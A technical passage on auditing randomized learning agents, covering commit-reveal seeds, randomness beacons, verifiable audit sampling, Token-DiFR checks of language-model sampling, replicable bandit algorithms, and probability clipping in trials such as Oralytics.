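The last party to reveal has an advantage, because it can calculate the result before anyone else. If it dislikes the result, it can withhold its number and claim a technical fault. If the others then start again, the probability of an outcome it wants can rise from 1/6 to 11/36, or 31%. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) mentions two remedies. One is a deposit that discourages parties from withholding their numbers. The other is a delay function, a calculation so slow that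 nobody can learn the result in time to withhold.

A beacon can also draw on a process that no single party runs. In *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness*, Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues (2026) extract random bits from the price movements of eleven cryptocurrencies. They found that trading in 2025 could have supplied a 256-bit value every five minutes without failure. Somebody still has to record the prices, though. When Takoma Park used financial data to audit its 2009 election, the independent auditor obtained slightly different prices. Such a discrepancy may be accidental, but a dishonest operator could try many slightly different price records and keep the one whose output it liked.

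Yeoh and colleagues propose replacing the VRF with a quantum computer, whose output even its owner can't calculate in advance. A client might run several draws in parallel and choose the best, so the protocol uses the first result published after a set time.

### Fixing everything before the draw

Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several sources. Applied to the headline site, their recipe has four ingredients.

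| Ingredient | Who fixes it, and when | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Secret seed S | The site, which publishes a commitment first | Outsiders predicting the draw |
| Beacon value | The beacon's operator, after the commitment | The site searching for a convenient S |
| Permanent identifier | Nobody can change it | The site trying several keys for one reader |
| Short random number | The reader, with her request | The site and the beacon's operator planning her draw together |

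The site should keep the number from the reader's first request. Otherwise she could reload the page with new numbers until she got the headline she wanted.

The site must also commit to each new policy before the beacon value for its draws appears. Otherwise, a site that knew a reader's u would be 0.8 could switch her from A to B by raising B's probability from 1/6 to 21%. Committing in advance slightly delays the use of what the agent has learned. With NIST's beacon, each of MSN's five-minute policies would wait up to a minute before going into use.

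The site can publish a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed the committed policy without revealing the policy. Such a proof demonstrates that a calculation is correct but keeps its inputs secret. These protocols are hard to get right. In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) used a computer to examine the protocol from *Accountable Algorithms*. They proposed two fixes and proved that the fixed protocol can hold both participants accountable.

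The site could still invent readers. Kroll and colleagues raise the same problem for the visa lottery, where the department could enter fictitious applicants and give a winning place to anyone it liked. On the headline site, fictitious readers who always click on A would lead the agent to favour A over B, even if every draw were honest.

### Choosing which decisions to check

An auditor will rarely have time to replay every decision, and a site that knows which ones she will check can falsify the rest. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents NoCherry, a protocol for choosing the sample. The site would hash every record, sign the list of hashes and register it with several independent servers. A beacon run by a network of operators releases a value every three seconds, and the second value released after the site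 signs the list determines which records it must reveal. The servers issue signed receipts, so anyone can later check that the site revealed the right records.

If the sample covers 10% of the records, it has a better than 99% chance of including at least one falsified record when there are fifty, but only a 10% chance when there is one. The method is therefore much better at catching widespread steering than a single record falsified to favour one reader.

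The site could also register many versions of its list, each with a different dummy record, and present only the one with the cleanest sample. With ten bad records in a thousand and a 10% sample, a single attempt escapes detection with probability 0.35, but the best of five escapes with probability 0.88. NoCherry prevents this by making the parties agree on a name for the list in advance and having each server accept only one list per name. The auditor also asks the servers directly which list they hold, so that the site cannot abandon an unlucky draw and blame a server. However, this means a genuine server failure makes the audit fail.

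The guarantee holds only if at least one of the chosen servers is honest and too few of the beacon's operators collude to control it. The guarantee covers only the records on the list, so the site can still leave out a steered decision. A reader who kept the VRF proof for her draw could expose the omission. The list takes 67 bytes per record, or about 5.8 gigabytes a day at a thousand decisions per second.

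*VeriLLM* (2025) also uses commitment before sampling to check machines that run a language model for others. Each machine publishes a fingerprint of its intermediate results, and a hash of all the fingerprints selects the positions to check. If the machines publish one after another, the last machine could try different false results until the hash selected positions where its work was correct. Adding a beacon value released after the last fingerprint would prevent this.

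### Checking a language model's draws

Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for routine use with large language models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token for a fairly small model. The paper's method, Token-DiFR, instead recalculates the draws and allows for rounding.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, l_i. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total,

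z_i = l_i + T·g_i,

where T is the temperature and the seed determines the noise g_i. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes the choice probabilities the same as under softmax. The method would therefore also work for an agent that chose headlines by softmax.

The provider and the verifier share the seed, so their noise is identical. The verifier runs the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model, recalculates every total and finds the token the provider should have drawn. The test statistic is that token's total minus the total of the token the provider claims to have drawn, so it is zero when the two tokens match.

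Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.31 for "cat", 2.30 for "dog" and 0.90 for "fish". If the provider's text has "dog", the gap from the highest total is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it has "fish", the gap is 1.41, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

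In the experiments, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, within 300 tokens and with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The test also detected a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens for two of the three models. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. When honest providers used different hardware, the standard version of the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in the largest model. An average can also hide a single steered token, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend additional statistics that give more weight to rare large gaps.

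Tests that check only the output distribution leave more room for cheating, because many different texts are statistically plausible. One such test measures how unlikely the tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a degraded model until its average matched the original's, but Token-DiFR still detected the change. Similarly, a site that showed B to a hand-picked 100 of its 600 readers could pass a test of overall proportions, but most of its choices of B would fail a check against a shared seed.

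The verifier needs the model's weights, the exact sampling procedure and the seed. Outsiders can therefore check open models, but only the provider can check a closed one. If the model always takes the highest-scoring token, the verifier doesn't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could behave honestly only on those requests. Token-DiFR also can't detect whether the provider tried several seeds before declaring one. Karvonen and colleagues say that providers must let customers set the seed for each request, which would also stop providers from choosing among seeds.

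### Keeping the draws secret

A customer who sets the seed, or knows it in advance, can exploit the draw. Suppose a company's bot offers a refund to one customer in ten to test whether refunds improve satisfaction, and that, like Microsoft's support bot, it computes the seed from the customer's ID and query without any secret value. A customer who knows the formula can try different wordings on her own computer until one produces a refund, which takes about ten attempts on average. The company then pays for more refunds than it planned and learns mainly about customers who were determined to get one.

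Rivals can exploit a known seed too. To make the headline agent abandon B, a rival needs visits in which B appears and gets no click. Five out of six fake visits would normally show A, but a rival who knows the seed and can predict the event keys can send only the visits that will show B, and do the same damage with a sixth of the traffic.

An operator can commit to a secret seed before the draws and reveal it later. This keeps outsiders from predicting the draws if the operator uses a new seed for each period and reveals it only after the period's last draw. The seed can't come from a public beacon alone, because everyone can read the beacon's value as soon as it appears.

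Insiders can still see the secret. Kroll and colleagues describe an employee of the US Multi-State Lottery Association who installed software on the computer that controlled the draws and used what he learned to buy winning tickets for its Hot Lotto game. A late beacon value gives an insider less time to act, and including the reader's own number keeps the insider from knowing the reader's draw before her request arrives.

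Waiting for the reveal can also be a problem. A reader who complains at noon can't check her draw until the site reveals S at midnight, and a participant in a six-month trial may have to wait until the trial ends. Some agents can't reveal their secret even then. The support bot has to answer a repeated query consistently, so it has to keep the same secret from day to day, and customers could calculate its later draws if it revealed that secret. A VRF suits such an agent better, because the operator can prove a single draw immediately without ever revealing the secret key.

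Revealing S can also expose users. Anyone who knows the policy and can work out a user's identifier and context could calculate what the agent chose for her. With MiWaves, the cannabis app, they could learn whether she received a message on a particular evening. Adding the user's own random number to the draw prevents the calculation, as long as only she, the operator and the auditor know that number.

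## Getting the same result from a second run

A replay can't show what would happen if the headline site started again with new readers, because they would click differently and the agent would learn different things. An auditor might ask whether the agent would choose the same actions again, while a scientist is more likely to ask whether the new data would support the same conclusion.

### The same actions despite new rewards

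Esfandiari, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023), in *Replicable Bandits*, call a bandit algorithm ρ-replicable if two runs with the same internal randomness but independent rewards choose exactly the same actions, from the first round to the last, with probability at least 1 − ρ:

P[(a_1, …, a_T) = (a'_1, …, a'_T)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

This has to hold whatever the arms' reward distributions are. The definition adapts one from *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022), which concerns algorithms that learn from a sample of data. In practice, the shared internal randomness is a seed. If ρ is 0.05, at least 19 out of 20 pairs of runs will match in every choice, even over a million rounds. Someone who has the seed and the record of one run can therefore predict every choice in the next.

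Some useless algorithms meet the definition. An agent that always shows headline A is perfectly replicable, and so is one that follows a random list of headlines fixed by the seed. Combining replicability with low regret is harder.

Ordinary bandit algorithms quickly fail to give the same result in a second run. Suppose the headline site updates after every reader, both runs show A to the first reader and B to the second, and the true click rates are 60% and 50%. Under Thompson sampling, the third reader sees A with probability 5/6 if only A got a click, 1/6 if only B did, and 1/2 otherwise. Even if both runs use the same draw u, they show the third reader different headlines with probability 25%. UCB1 picks the headline with more clicks, and if ties go to A, two runs differ at the third reader with probability 32%. After two runs differ, they collect different data, which makes further differences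 more likely.

Esfandiari and colleagues explain why UCB can't be repaired by rounding the average rewards in every round so that two runs usually get identical numbers. With K arms and T rounds, up to KT averages have to match, so each can differ with probability at most ρ/(KT). That takes at least K²T² trials of each arm. For two headlines and a thousand readers, the site would have to show each headline four million times.

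### Deciding rarely, against a random threshold

The problem would be easy if the operator knew the gap between the headlines' click rates. With a gap of 10 percentage points, the site could show each headline to a thousand readers and then switch permanently to the one with more clicks. It would pick the worse headline about three times in a million, so two runs would almost always match. But if the gap were one point, two runs of the same plan would choose different headlines 44% of the time.

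An agent that doesn't know A's true lead has to use the data to decide when to stop exploring. Suppose it stops when the measured lead reaches 10 points, and the true lead is exactly 10 points. Each run has about an even chance of measuring a lead of at least 10 points when the agent checks, so two runs disagree about whether to stop about half the time. More readers don't help, because the measured lead gets closer to 10 points but is still equally likely to fall on either side.

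Replicable algorithms divide each run into phases and decide only at the end of each phase, which leaves far fewer chances for two runs to disagree. They also draw the decision threshold at random, using a seed that both runs share. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 8 and 12 points, and the two runs measure leads of 9.8 and 10.2. They disagree only if the threshold falls between those two numbers, which has a probability of 0.4/4, or 10%.

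The site has to show each headline to about 120,000 readers to measure the lead with a typical error of 0.2 points. Halving the chance of disagreement, ρ, means halving this error, which takes four times as many readers, so the number of readers needed for replicability grows as 1/ρ².

Komiyama, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits*, turn the idea into a general bound. The chance that two runs differ is at most

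2·g + (the sum of d over all the decisions),

where g is the chance that the estimates in a run are badly wrong at some point, and d is the chance that two runs with good estimates disagree on a particular decision, given that they have agreed so far. A designer can therefore treat ρ as a budget and divide it among the decisions.

### Replicable Explore-then-Commit

Komiyama and colleagues' simplest algorithm, Replicable Explore-then-Commit (REC), makes one kind of decision, which is whether to stop exploring. It works as follows.

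1. In phase p, the agent tries every arm until each has had N_p = 8·a^(2p)·σ² trials in total, rounded up. Here σ measures the noise in the rewards and is 1/2 for clicks. With a = 2, the total quadruples from one phase to the next.
2. The agent calculates the lead of the best-looking arm over the second best.
3. It takes a number U_p, uniform between 0 and 1, from the shared seed, and compares the lead with (2 + U_p)·c_p.
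4. If the lead is at least that large, the agent commits to the leading arm for the rest of the run. Otherwise it starts the next phase.

The margin c_p shrinks as the data accumulate. With P as the maximum number of phases, it is

c_p = a^(−p) · max( 2.25·√(ln(18K²P/ρ)) / ρ , √(ln(KTP)) ).

The first term in the brackets is for replicability, and the second keeps regret low by preventing the agent from committing to the wrong arm.

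The proof shows that two runs give different results with probability at most ρ. With probability at least 1 − ρ/18, every measured difference between two arms stays within c_p·ρ/2.25 of the truth throughout a run. When this holds in both runs, they can differ in only one phase, because the lead is too small to pass even the lowest threshold, 2c_p, before that phase and large enough to pass the highest, 3c_p, after it. In that phase, the two measured leads differ by at most 2ρ·c_p/2.25. The threshold is drawn uniformly from an interval of length c_p, so it falls between them with probability at most 2ρ/2.25 = 8ρ/9. Adding ρ/18 for each run, to cover the chance that its measurements are less accurate, gives ρ.

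With the constants from this proof, the algorithm is very slow. If two headlines had a gap of 10 points, with a million readers, a = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the agent would have to show each headline about 8.4 million times before the lead could pass the threshold, so it would never commit. It would show each headline to half the readers and lose 50,000 clicks, as many as if it had tossed a coin for each reader. In their simulations, Komiyama and colleagues tuned the thresholds instead of using the values from the proof.

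REC's log is also poorly suited to off-policy evaluation. After REC commits to an arm, it collects no data on the others. While it explores, it tries each arm a fixed number of times, so the log has useful action probabilities only if the seed also shuffles the order of the trials.

### Why the agent has to be random

Removing an agent's randomness can make it harder to replicate. Komiyama and colleagues prove that a deterministic algorithm can't be ρ-replicable for any ρ below 1/2 if its regret per round becomes negligible in long runs.

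To see why, suppose headline B's click rate is 50% and A's can vary. If A's rate is 60%, a good agent will show A to most readers in more than two thirds of long runs. If A's rate is 40%, it will do so in fewer than a third. The probability of each possible pattern of clicks changes continuously with A's click rate, so the probability that A gets the majority does too. That probability must therefore be exactly 1/2 at some click rate between 40% and 60%. At that rate, two independent runs give the majority to the same headline only half the time, so their sequences of actions differ at least half the time.

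The same limit applies beyond bandits. *Replicability and stability in learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) uses a topological fixed-point theorem to show that for many learning tasks, no algorithm can reliably give the same output on two samples unless the runs share their randomness.

A shared random threshold avoids the limit by varying the level of evidence at which the agent switches from B to A. Any agent that learns must switch at some level, and if that level is fixed, some true click rate puts the evidence right at it. If the level is random, any given click rate puts the evidence close to it for at most a small share of seeds.

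The guarantee is therefore an average over seeds. Once the operator fixes a seed, the agent is deterministic. If its regret is still low, the theorem applies, so at some click rate two runs with that seed will match at most half the time. This is harmless if the click rates are unrelated to the seed, but someone who knew the seed and could influence the clicks could deliberately produce such a rate.

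### The price of exact agreement

Esfandiari and colleagues' best algorithm for the basic bandit problem runs trials in batches and, after each batch, eliminates the arms that trail the leader by more than a random margin. To make two runs agree, it multiplies the number of trials in every batch by about K²/ρ², where K is the number of arms and ρ is the allowed probability that the runs differ. The agent makes a decision about each arm, so each decision can have only about a ρ/K chance of differing between runs, and the number of trials grows with the inverse square of that chance. Regret rises by the same factor, which is 40,000 for K = 10 and ρ = 0.05, ignoring constants.

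Komiyama and colleagues set the margin to the larger of the one needed for replicability and the one needed for low regret. The two requirements then contribute terms that add instead of multiply, so the factor of K²/ρ² no longer applies to the main term, ln T, but only to a term that grows like ln ln T. Between a million rounds and a trillion, ln T doubles, while for K = 10 and ρ = 0.05 the replicability term rises by 9%.

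The table shows the bounds for these values and a million rounds. H is the sum of 1/D over the worse arms, where D is an arm's gap to the best one. All the bounds omit constant factors, and the last row assumes that the worse arms have equal gaps.

| Algorithm | Bound on regret | K = 10, ρ = 0.05, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB or Thompson sampling | H·ln T | 14·H |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | H·K²·ln T/ρ² | 553,000·H |
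| Komiyama and colleagues, removing arms one by one | H·[ln T + K²·ln(K·ln T/ρ)/ρ²] | 317,000·H |
| REC | H·[ln T + ln(K·ln T/ρ)/ρ²] | 3,200·H |

If each of the nine worse arms has a gap of 0.1, H is 90 and even the bound for REC is 287,000. An agent that always chose a worse arm would lose only 100,000 in a million rounds, so none of the three replicable algorithms has a useful guarantee in this case.

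The title of Komiyama and colleagues' paper is accurate only for extremely long runs. By their own rule of thumb, the extra cost of REC is negligible once

ln T ≥ ln(K/ρ)/ρ².

For two arms and ρ = 0.3, this takes about 1.4 billion rounds. For ρ = 0.1, it takes about 10^130.

In practice, replicability can add much less regret than these bounds suggest. Komiyama and colleagues simulated two bandit problems over 10,000 rounds with tuned thresholds. UCB1 had a regret of 338 in the first problem and 114 in the second. Their Replicable Successive Elimination, which can either commit to one arm at once or remove arms one by one, had 626 and 683, about two and six times as much. REC did slightly better in the first problem, with 597, but had 1,957 in the second, where removing arms one by one was more efficient.

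Better algorithms can't eliminate the extra regret entirely. For two arms, Komiyama and colleagues prove that any ρ-replicable algorithm must sometimes have regret of order 1/(ρ²D), up to a logarithmic factor. A replicable agent has to measure the gap to within a fraction ρ of its size, whereas an ordinary agent only has to identify the better arm.

Ordinary significance tests assume that the number of trials of each arm was fixed in advance, which isn't true of most bandit data. Komiyama and colleagues point out that if the algorithm is 0.025-replicable (ρ = 0.025), an analyst can still run an ordinary test at the 2.5% level and keep the overall risk of a false positive below 5%. However, the factor 1/ρ² is then 1,600.

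### Constraints and pairwise comparisons

Two papers from 2026 extend exact replicability to harder problems. In *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, Bollini, Genalti and colleagues consider agents that must keep an unwanted effect within a limit. Suppose a strong reminder works best but annoys 40% of users, a mild one annoys 10%, and the operator wants to annoy no more than 25%. The best allowed policy sends each reminder half the time. An algorithm that works by eliminating reminders can't settle on such a mixture, and it might discard a reminder that the best mixture needs.

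Bollini and colleagues therefore start from UCB. Their basic algorithm, for problems without constraints, picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound and plays it until that arm's number of trials has doubled. With two arms and a million rounds, the agent makes at most about 40 decisions. At each decision, it rounds the average rewards to a grid whose position comes from the shared seed, so two runs usually use identical rounded averages.

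One extension caps the total amount by which the agent exceeds the cost limit over the run. Another keeps the expected cost within the limit in every round, with high probability, but the operator has to supply a policy known to be safe, which the agent mixes with its own choices. In both cases regret grows roughly as √T, the same rate as for algorithms that aren't replicable.

*Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose two options at a time and learn only which one won. Developers of language models collect human preferences this way, and the pairs the agent chooses determine the model's training data. Agreement between runs is harder to achieve in this setting because an option's score depends on its opponents. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 in 55% of comparisons and option 3 in 80%, while option 2 beats option 3 in 95%. Option 1 beats both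 others, but option 2 has the higher average score because it beats option 3 so often. An agent that dropped every option far below the top average could discard the best one.

Deb and colleagues' general algorithm removes only the lowest-scoring option at each step. This requires many more estimates, each of which could differ between runs, so the overhead factor rises to K⁴/ρ². If the preferences are consistent enough that the best option always has the highest average, the agent can remove several options at once, and the factor falls to K²/ρ². Nobody knows whether the K² is necessary, even for ordinary bandits, because the existing lower bound covers only two options.

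They also measured how much each part of the method contributes. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote summaries of Wikipedia articles in six styles, and a second copy of the model judged pairs of summaries while playing a humanities student who prefers long ones. The target was for 75% of paired runs to match throughout 30,000 rounds. The share that matched was 79.5% with phases and shared random rounding, 29% with phases alone, and zero with an ordinary dueling algorithm.

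### The same conclusion from a new trial

A medical researcher repeats a trial to find out whether the treatment still appears to work, so the new participants don't need to receive the same sequence of treatments. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) examines when a repeat would give the same result if a learning agent assigns the treatments. The paper assumes that the repeat uses the same algorithm and the same analysis on a new sample from the same population.

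In these trials the agent usually learns from all participants' data together. It also uses a simple model of how people respond, because the data are noisy and there are few participants. This model is likely to be wrong in some respects. The analysts' own model may be wrong too, and they can't easily replace it afterwards, because trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their analysis in advance.

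In Zhang and colleagues' first example, an app can send each person a prompt on only two occasions. The prompt has no effect the first time, but the second time it lowers the outcome by 0.25, perhaps because people have grown tired of it. The app prompts a random half of the participants on the first occasion, and the agent uses the results to set the probabilities of sending a prompt on the second.

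Since the prompt has no effect at first, any difference between the two groups is due to chance, but an epsilon-greedy agent still favours whichever group did better. With ε = 0.1, it prompts either 95% of people on the second occasion, for an average outcome of −0.119 over both occasions, or 5%, for an average of −0.006. Prompting half the people each time would have given −0.0625, so the agent will do better than that in half of all trials and worse in the other half.

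A larger trial doesn't help, because it makes the chance difference smaller but the agent responds only to its sign. With Thompson sampling, the two options are again tied, so even in a large trial the share of people prompted on the second occasion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The average outcome can therefore be anywhere between −0.125 and 0. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 trials of 100,000 people with each algorithm, the results didn't converge on a single value.

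In another of their examples, the estimated effect of the treatment itself changes sign. Each person has a score x between 0 and 1, and the true effect of treatment is 1/3 − 2x + 2x². It is positive for people with low or high scores, negative for those in the middle, and zero on average. Both the agent and the analyst assume that the effect is linear in x. The line that best fits the whole population is flat at zero.

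After the first round, the agent's line slopes slightly up or down by chance. The agent then mostly treats the people for whom the line is above zero, which changes who is in the treated group and therefore changes the analyst's line. With ε = 0.1, the estimated effect at x = 0 tends to about −0.08 as the trial grows if the agent favours people with scores above 0.5, and to about +0.05 if it favours people with scores below 0.5. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, increasing the trial from 100,000 people to a million hardly reduced the spread of this estimate.

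In both examples, the average of the estimates over many trials is correct. This doesn't help a scientist who has run only one.

### Algorithms whose probabilities settle

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the agent's action probabilities, which differ between trials however many people take part. They therefore call an algorithm replicable if, at every decision time, the difference between the action probabilities learned in two independent trials converges in probability to zero as the number of participants grows. This convergence must be uniform over all the populations under consideration, including those in which two treatments are equally good. The two trials don't have to share a seed or take the same actions.

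Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling don't meet the definition because a tiny change in the data can greatly change their probabilities when two treatments are tied or nearly tied. Softmax meets it if its temperature stays fixed. In the first example with 100,000 people, the chance difference between the groups is typically about 0.006. At a temperature of 0.2, softmax would then prompt 50.8% or 49.2% of people on the second occasion, and the average outcome would be within about 0.001 of −0.0625 in both cases. If the designer lets the temperature fall towards zero as the trial grows, softmax becomes as abrupt as epsilon-greedy and no longer meets the definition.

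Several recent digital health trials, including those of the toothbrushing app Oralytics, have used a modified form of Thompson sampling that passes this test. Many older methods for adaptive clinical trials also pass, because they keep the assignment probabilities away from 0 and 1.

For algorithms that pass, Zhang and colleagues prove that a wide range of standard estimates converge on the right value, even if the model behind them is wrong, as long as the agent also keeps exploring enough. Under stronger conditions, including a fixed minimum probability for every action, the estimates are approximately normally distributed in large trials. The analyst can then calculate valid confidence intervals with a formula that accounts for the agent's learning.

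They tested the idea in two simulated settings, with 1,000 trials in each. In the synthetic one, each person faced 50 decisions, and earlier treatments affected later responses. The other used data from the Oralytics pilot study to imitate a ten-week trial with two decisions a day. Its outcome was seconds of brushing, minus any time spent pressing too hard. The table gives the average outcome and how often an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

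| Simulation | Average, softmax | Average, epsilon-greedy | Coverage, softmax | Coverage, epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 100 people | 0.212 | 0.43 | 95.0% | 61.1% |
| Synthetic, 1,000 people | 0.213 | 0.46 | 93.8% | 23.1% |
| Oralytics, 100 people | 93.96 | 94.1 | 94.2% | 95.1% |

In the synthetic setting, the intervals for epsilon-greedy got worse as the trial grew, because they narrowed as in an ordinary trial while the actual spread between trials shrank more slowly. With 1,000 people, the true variance was about 16 times the estimated one. Epsilon-greedy caused no such problem in the Oralytics setting. Whether the problem occurs depends on how people respond, which the designers may not know before the trial.

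The synthetic results also suggest that replicability can mean giving up reward. Epsilon-greedy earned about twice as much as softmax, so the participants would have been better off with it, even though the analysts couldn't trust its results. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can meet their definition and also have the lowest possible regret.

### Whether two runs should share a seed

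Zhang and colleagues object that ρ-replicability keeps the agent's internal randomness constant, so it covers only repetitions that start from the same random seed. A scientist who repeats a trial normally wants to know whether the finding still holds when all the incidental details, including the seed, are different.

One reply is that sharing a seed is easy. Esfandiari and colleagues allow it because the designer controls the seed but not the rewards. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) adds that for some learning tasks, no algorithm can give the same output on two samples without shared randomness, so anyone who insists on identical behaviour may have to share the seed.

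The runs also need to share very little randomness. Hopkins and Moran (2025), in *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, calculate how many shared random bits an algorithm needs to give the same output on two samples. If the best deterministic algorithm for a task gives the same output on both samples with probability η, then log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ρ) shared bits, rounded up, are enough for ρ-replicability. For η = 1/2 and ρ = 0.05, that is six bits. The result applies to learning from a sample and doesn't bound a bandit's regret. But REC also needs little shared randomness, since it uses one random number per phase and has at most ten phases in a run of a million readers.

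These replies show that a shared seed is practical and often unavoidable, but they don't fully answer the objection. Suppose A's true lead is 10 points and the random threshold lies between 8 and 12. If the seed sets the threshold at 9, nearly every run stops exploring at the end of this phase. If it sets the threshold at 11, nearly every run continues. Two teams that shared a seed would get the same sequence of actions, and neither would learn that another seed gives a different one. In this example the difference hardly matters to a scientist, because the agent will almost certainly settle on A either way. She needs runs with different seeds to reach the same conclusion, whereas ρ-replicability requires runs with the same seed to take the same actions.

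It suits an auditor better, because she can get the seed from the operator. If she reruns a 0.05-replicable agent with that seed on new readers from the same population and the actions differ, then either the readers' behaviour or the software has changed, or an event with a probability of at most 5% has occurred. This test doesn't work on an ordinary Thompson sampling agent, because two of its runs would differ even if nothing had changed.

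For a second run to give the same result, the operator has to plan how to generate the random numbers. Microsoft's Decision Service seeds each draw with the event's key, and a new run would have new keys. Numbers that both runs must share, such as REC's thresholds, should instead come from a master seed and the phase number. If the operator has kept the master seed secret, the auditor needs access to it before the second run can begin.

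## Limiting or removing the randomness

An operator who can't accept the regret that comes with exact replicability can keep an ordinary bandit algorithm and limit its choices, for example by setting a minimum probability for every option or by removing the random draws altogether. Each limit makes some part of the behaviour easier to audit, but some add far more regret than others.

### Floors and ceilings

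Clipping forces every action probability to stay between a floor and a ceiling. For two options, *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) gives the rule as

clip(p) = min(p_max, max(p, p_min)).

On the two-headline site, clipping each headline's probability to between 10% and 90% would leave B's early probability of 1/6 unchanged. After 298 trials of each headline, plain Thompson sampling gives B a probability below one in a billion, which clipping would raise to 10%.

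The floor keeps every option measurable. An auditor estimating the click rate for "everyone sees B" will always have some readers who saw B, and none of them will get a weight above 10. The ceiling prevents any decision from becoming certain. With K options, the ceiling can be at most 1 − (K−1)·p_min, so a 5% floor on each of ten options leaves at most 55% for the best one. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) handles several options by finding the permitted probabilities closest to the original ones.

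In the long run, clipping makes single decisions harder to predict. An unclipped agent eventually picks the best option almost every time. But if clipping keeps the probability of each of two options at 10% or higher, someone who always predicts the better one will be wrong at least 10% of the time on average, however long the run.

Clipping also simplifies logging. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes an agent in which an ensemble of models votes on whether to send an activity suggestion. If all the models agree, the share of votes for sending is 0 or 1, and clipping moves it to the nearest limit. The software then uses the clipped share as the probability of sending the suggestion, so the log records the exact probability rather than an estimate.

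A gentler alternative is to raise each probability to a power c between 0 and 1, then rescale them to add up to 1. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* calls this a popular choice in clinical trials. With c = 0.5, B's probability of 1/6 becomes 31%. But a probability of one in a billion becomes only about 3 in 100,000, so damping does not guarantee a minimum probability, and the same paper notes that trials may add clipping limits.

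### The range in the Oralytics trial

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, kept the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agent made 140 decisions for each of 79 participants. The limits therefore kept the expected number of prompts per participant between 28 and 112.

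The main reason for the range was statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists. The trial's main question was whether sending prompts improved brushing. If the agent had soon settled on either sending or withholding prompts in most situations, the researchers would have had few cases of the other action for comparison. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) add in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that they kept the policy random so that learning could continue. Randomness also allows analyses that nobody planned before the trial.

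The designers built the limits into a smooth curve. Plain Thompson sampling draws a plausible effect of the prompt and sends the prompt if that effect is positive, so the probability of sending it jumps from 0 to 1 as the drawn effect passes zero. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this step with an S-shaped curve that rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and averages the curve over the agent's beliefs. A small difference in the data then changes the probability only slightly. A hard limit wouldn't achieve this, since the epsilon-greedy agent in the previous section always kept its probabilities between 5% and 95% and its trials still gave two different results.

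Designers choose different ranges for different purposes. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) uses the same limits as Oralytics for the cannabis app, while earlier Oralytics simulations used limits of 0.1 and 0.9. The simulations in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* set the floor at 0.01.

The Oralytics agent still learned within its limits. Trella and colleagues compared its estimates with those from 500 simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in a given situation. The comparison indicated that the agent had really learned to favour evening prompts for participants who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that morning prompts didn't help participants who were brushing well and using the app, but the floor still made it send those participants a prompt at least one time in five.

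Clipping limits the average number of prompts but not the number in any particular week. At a constant probability of 0.8, a participant has a 4.4% chance of receiving all 14 possible prompts in a week, and at 0.2 she has the same chance of receiving none. The trial therefore had separate alarms for too many and too few prompts.

### What a floor costs

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the worse of two options trails by 0.1, the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the run lasts a million decisions. With a 10% floor, the agent chooses the worse option at least 100,000 times on average. Its expected regret is therefore at least

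0.1 · 1,000,000 · 0.1 = 10,000.

Without clipping, Gaussian Thompson sampling loses about 276, by the count formula. The gap widens with time, because the loss from the floor grows in proportion to the length of the run, while the unclipped agent's regret grows only logarithmically. Over ten million decisions, the loss from the floor is 100,000 and the unclipped agent's regret is about 322.

By the rough estimate given earlier, an unclipped agent has only about a one in 10,000 chance of losing more than 10,000. With the floor, a loss of that size is normal. The floor does give the operator some protection, because if early bad luck turns the agent away from the best option, it still tries that option sometimes and soon discovers the mistake.

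In a short run, the floor may add few extra choices of the worse option. Over 20,000 decisions, the count formula gives about 1,980 such choices, and the floor requires an average of at least 2,000. The whole Oralytics trial involved about 11,000 decisions, but the MSN homepage makes that many in seconds, so a floor that suits a clinical trial could add a very large number of worse choices on a busy website.

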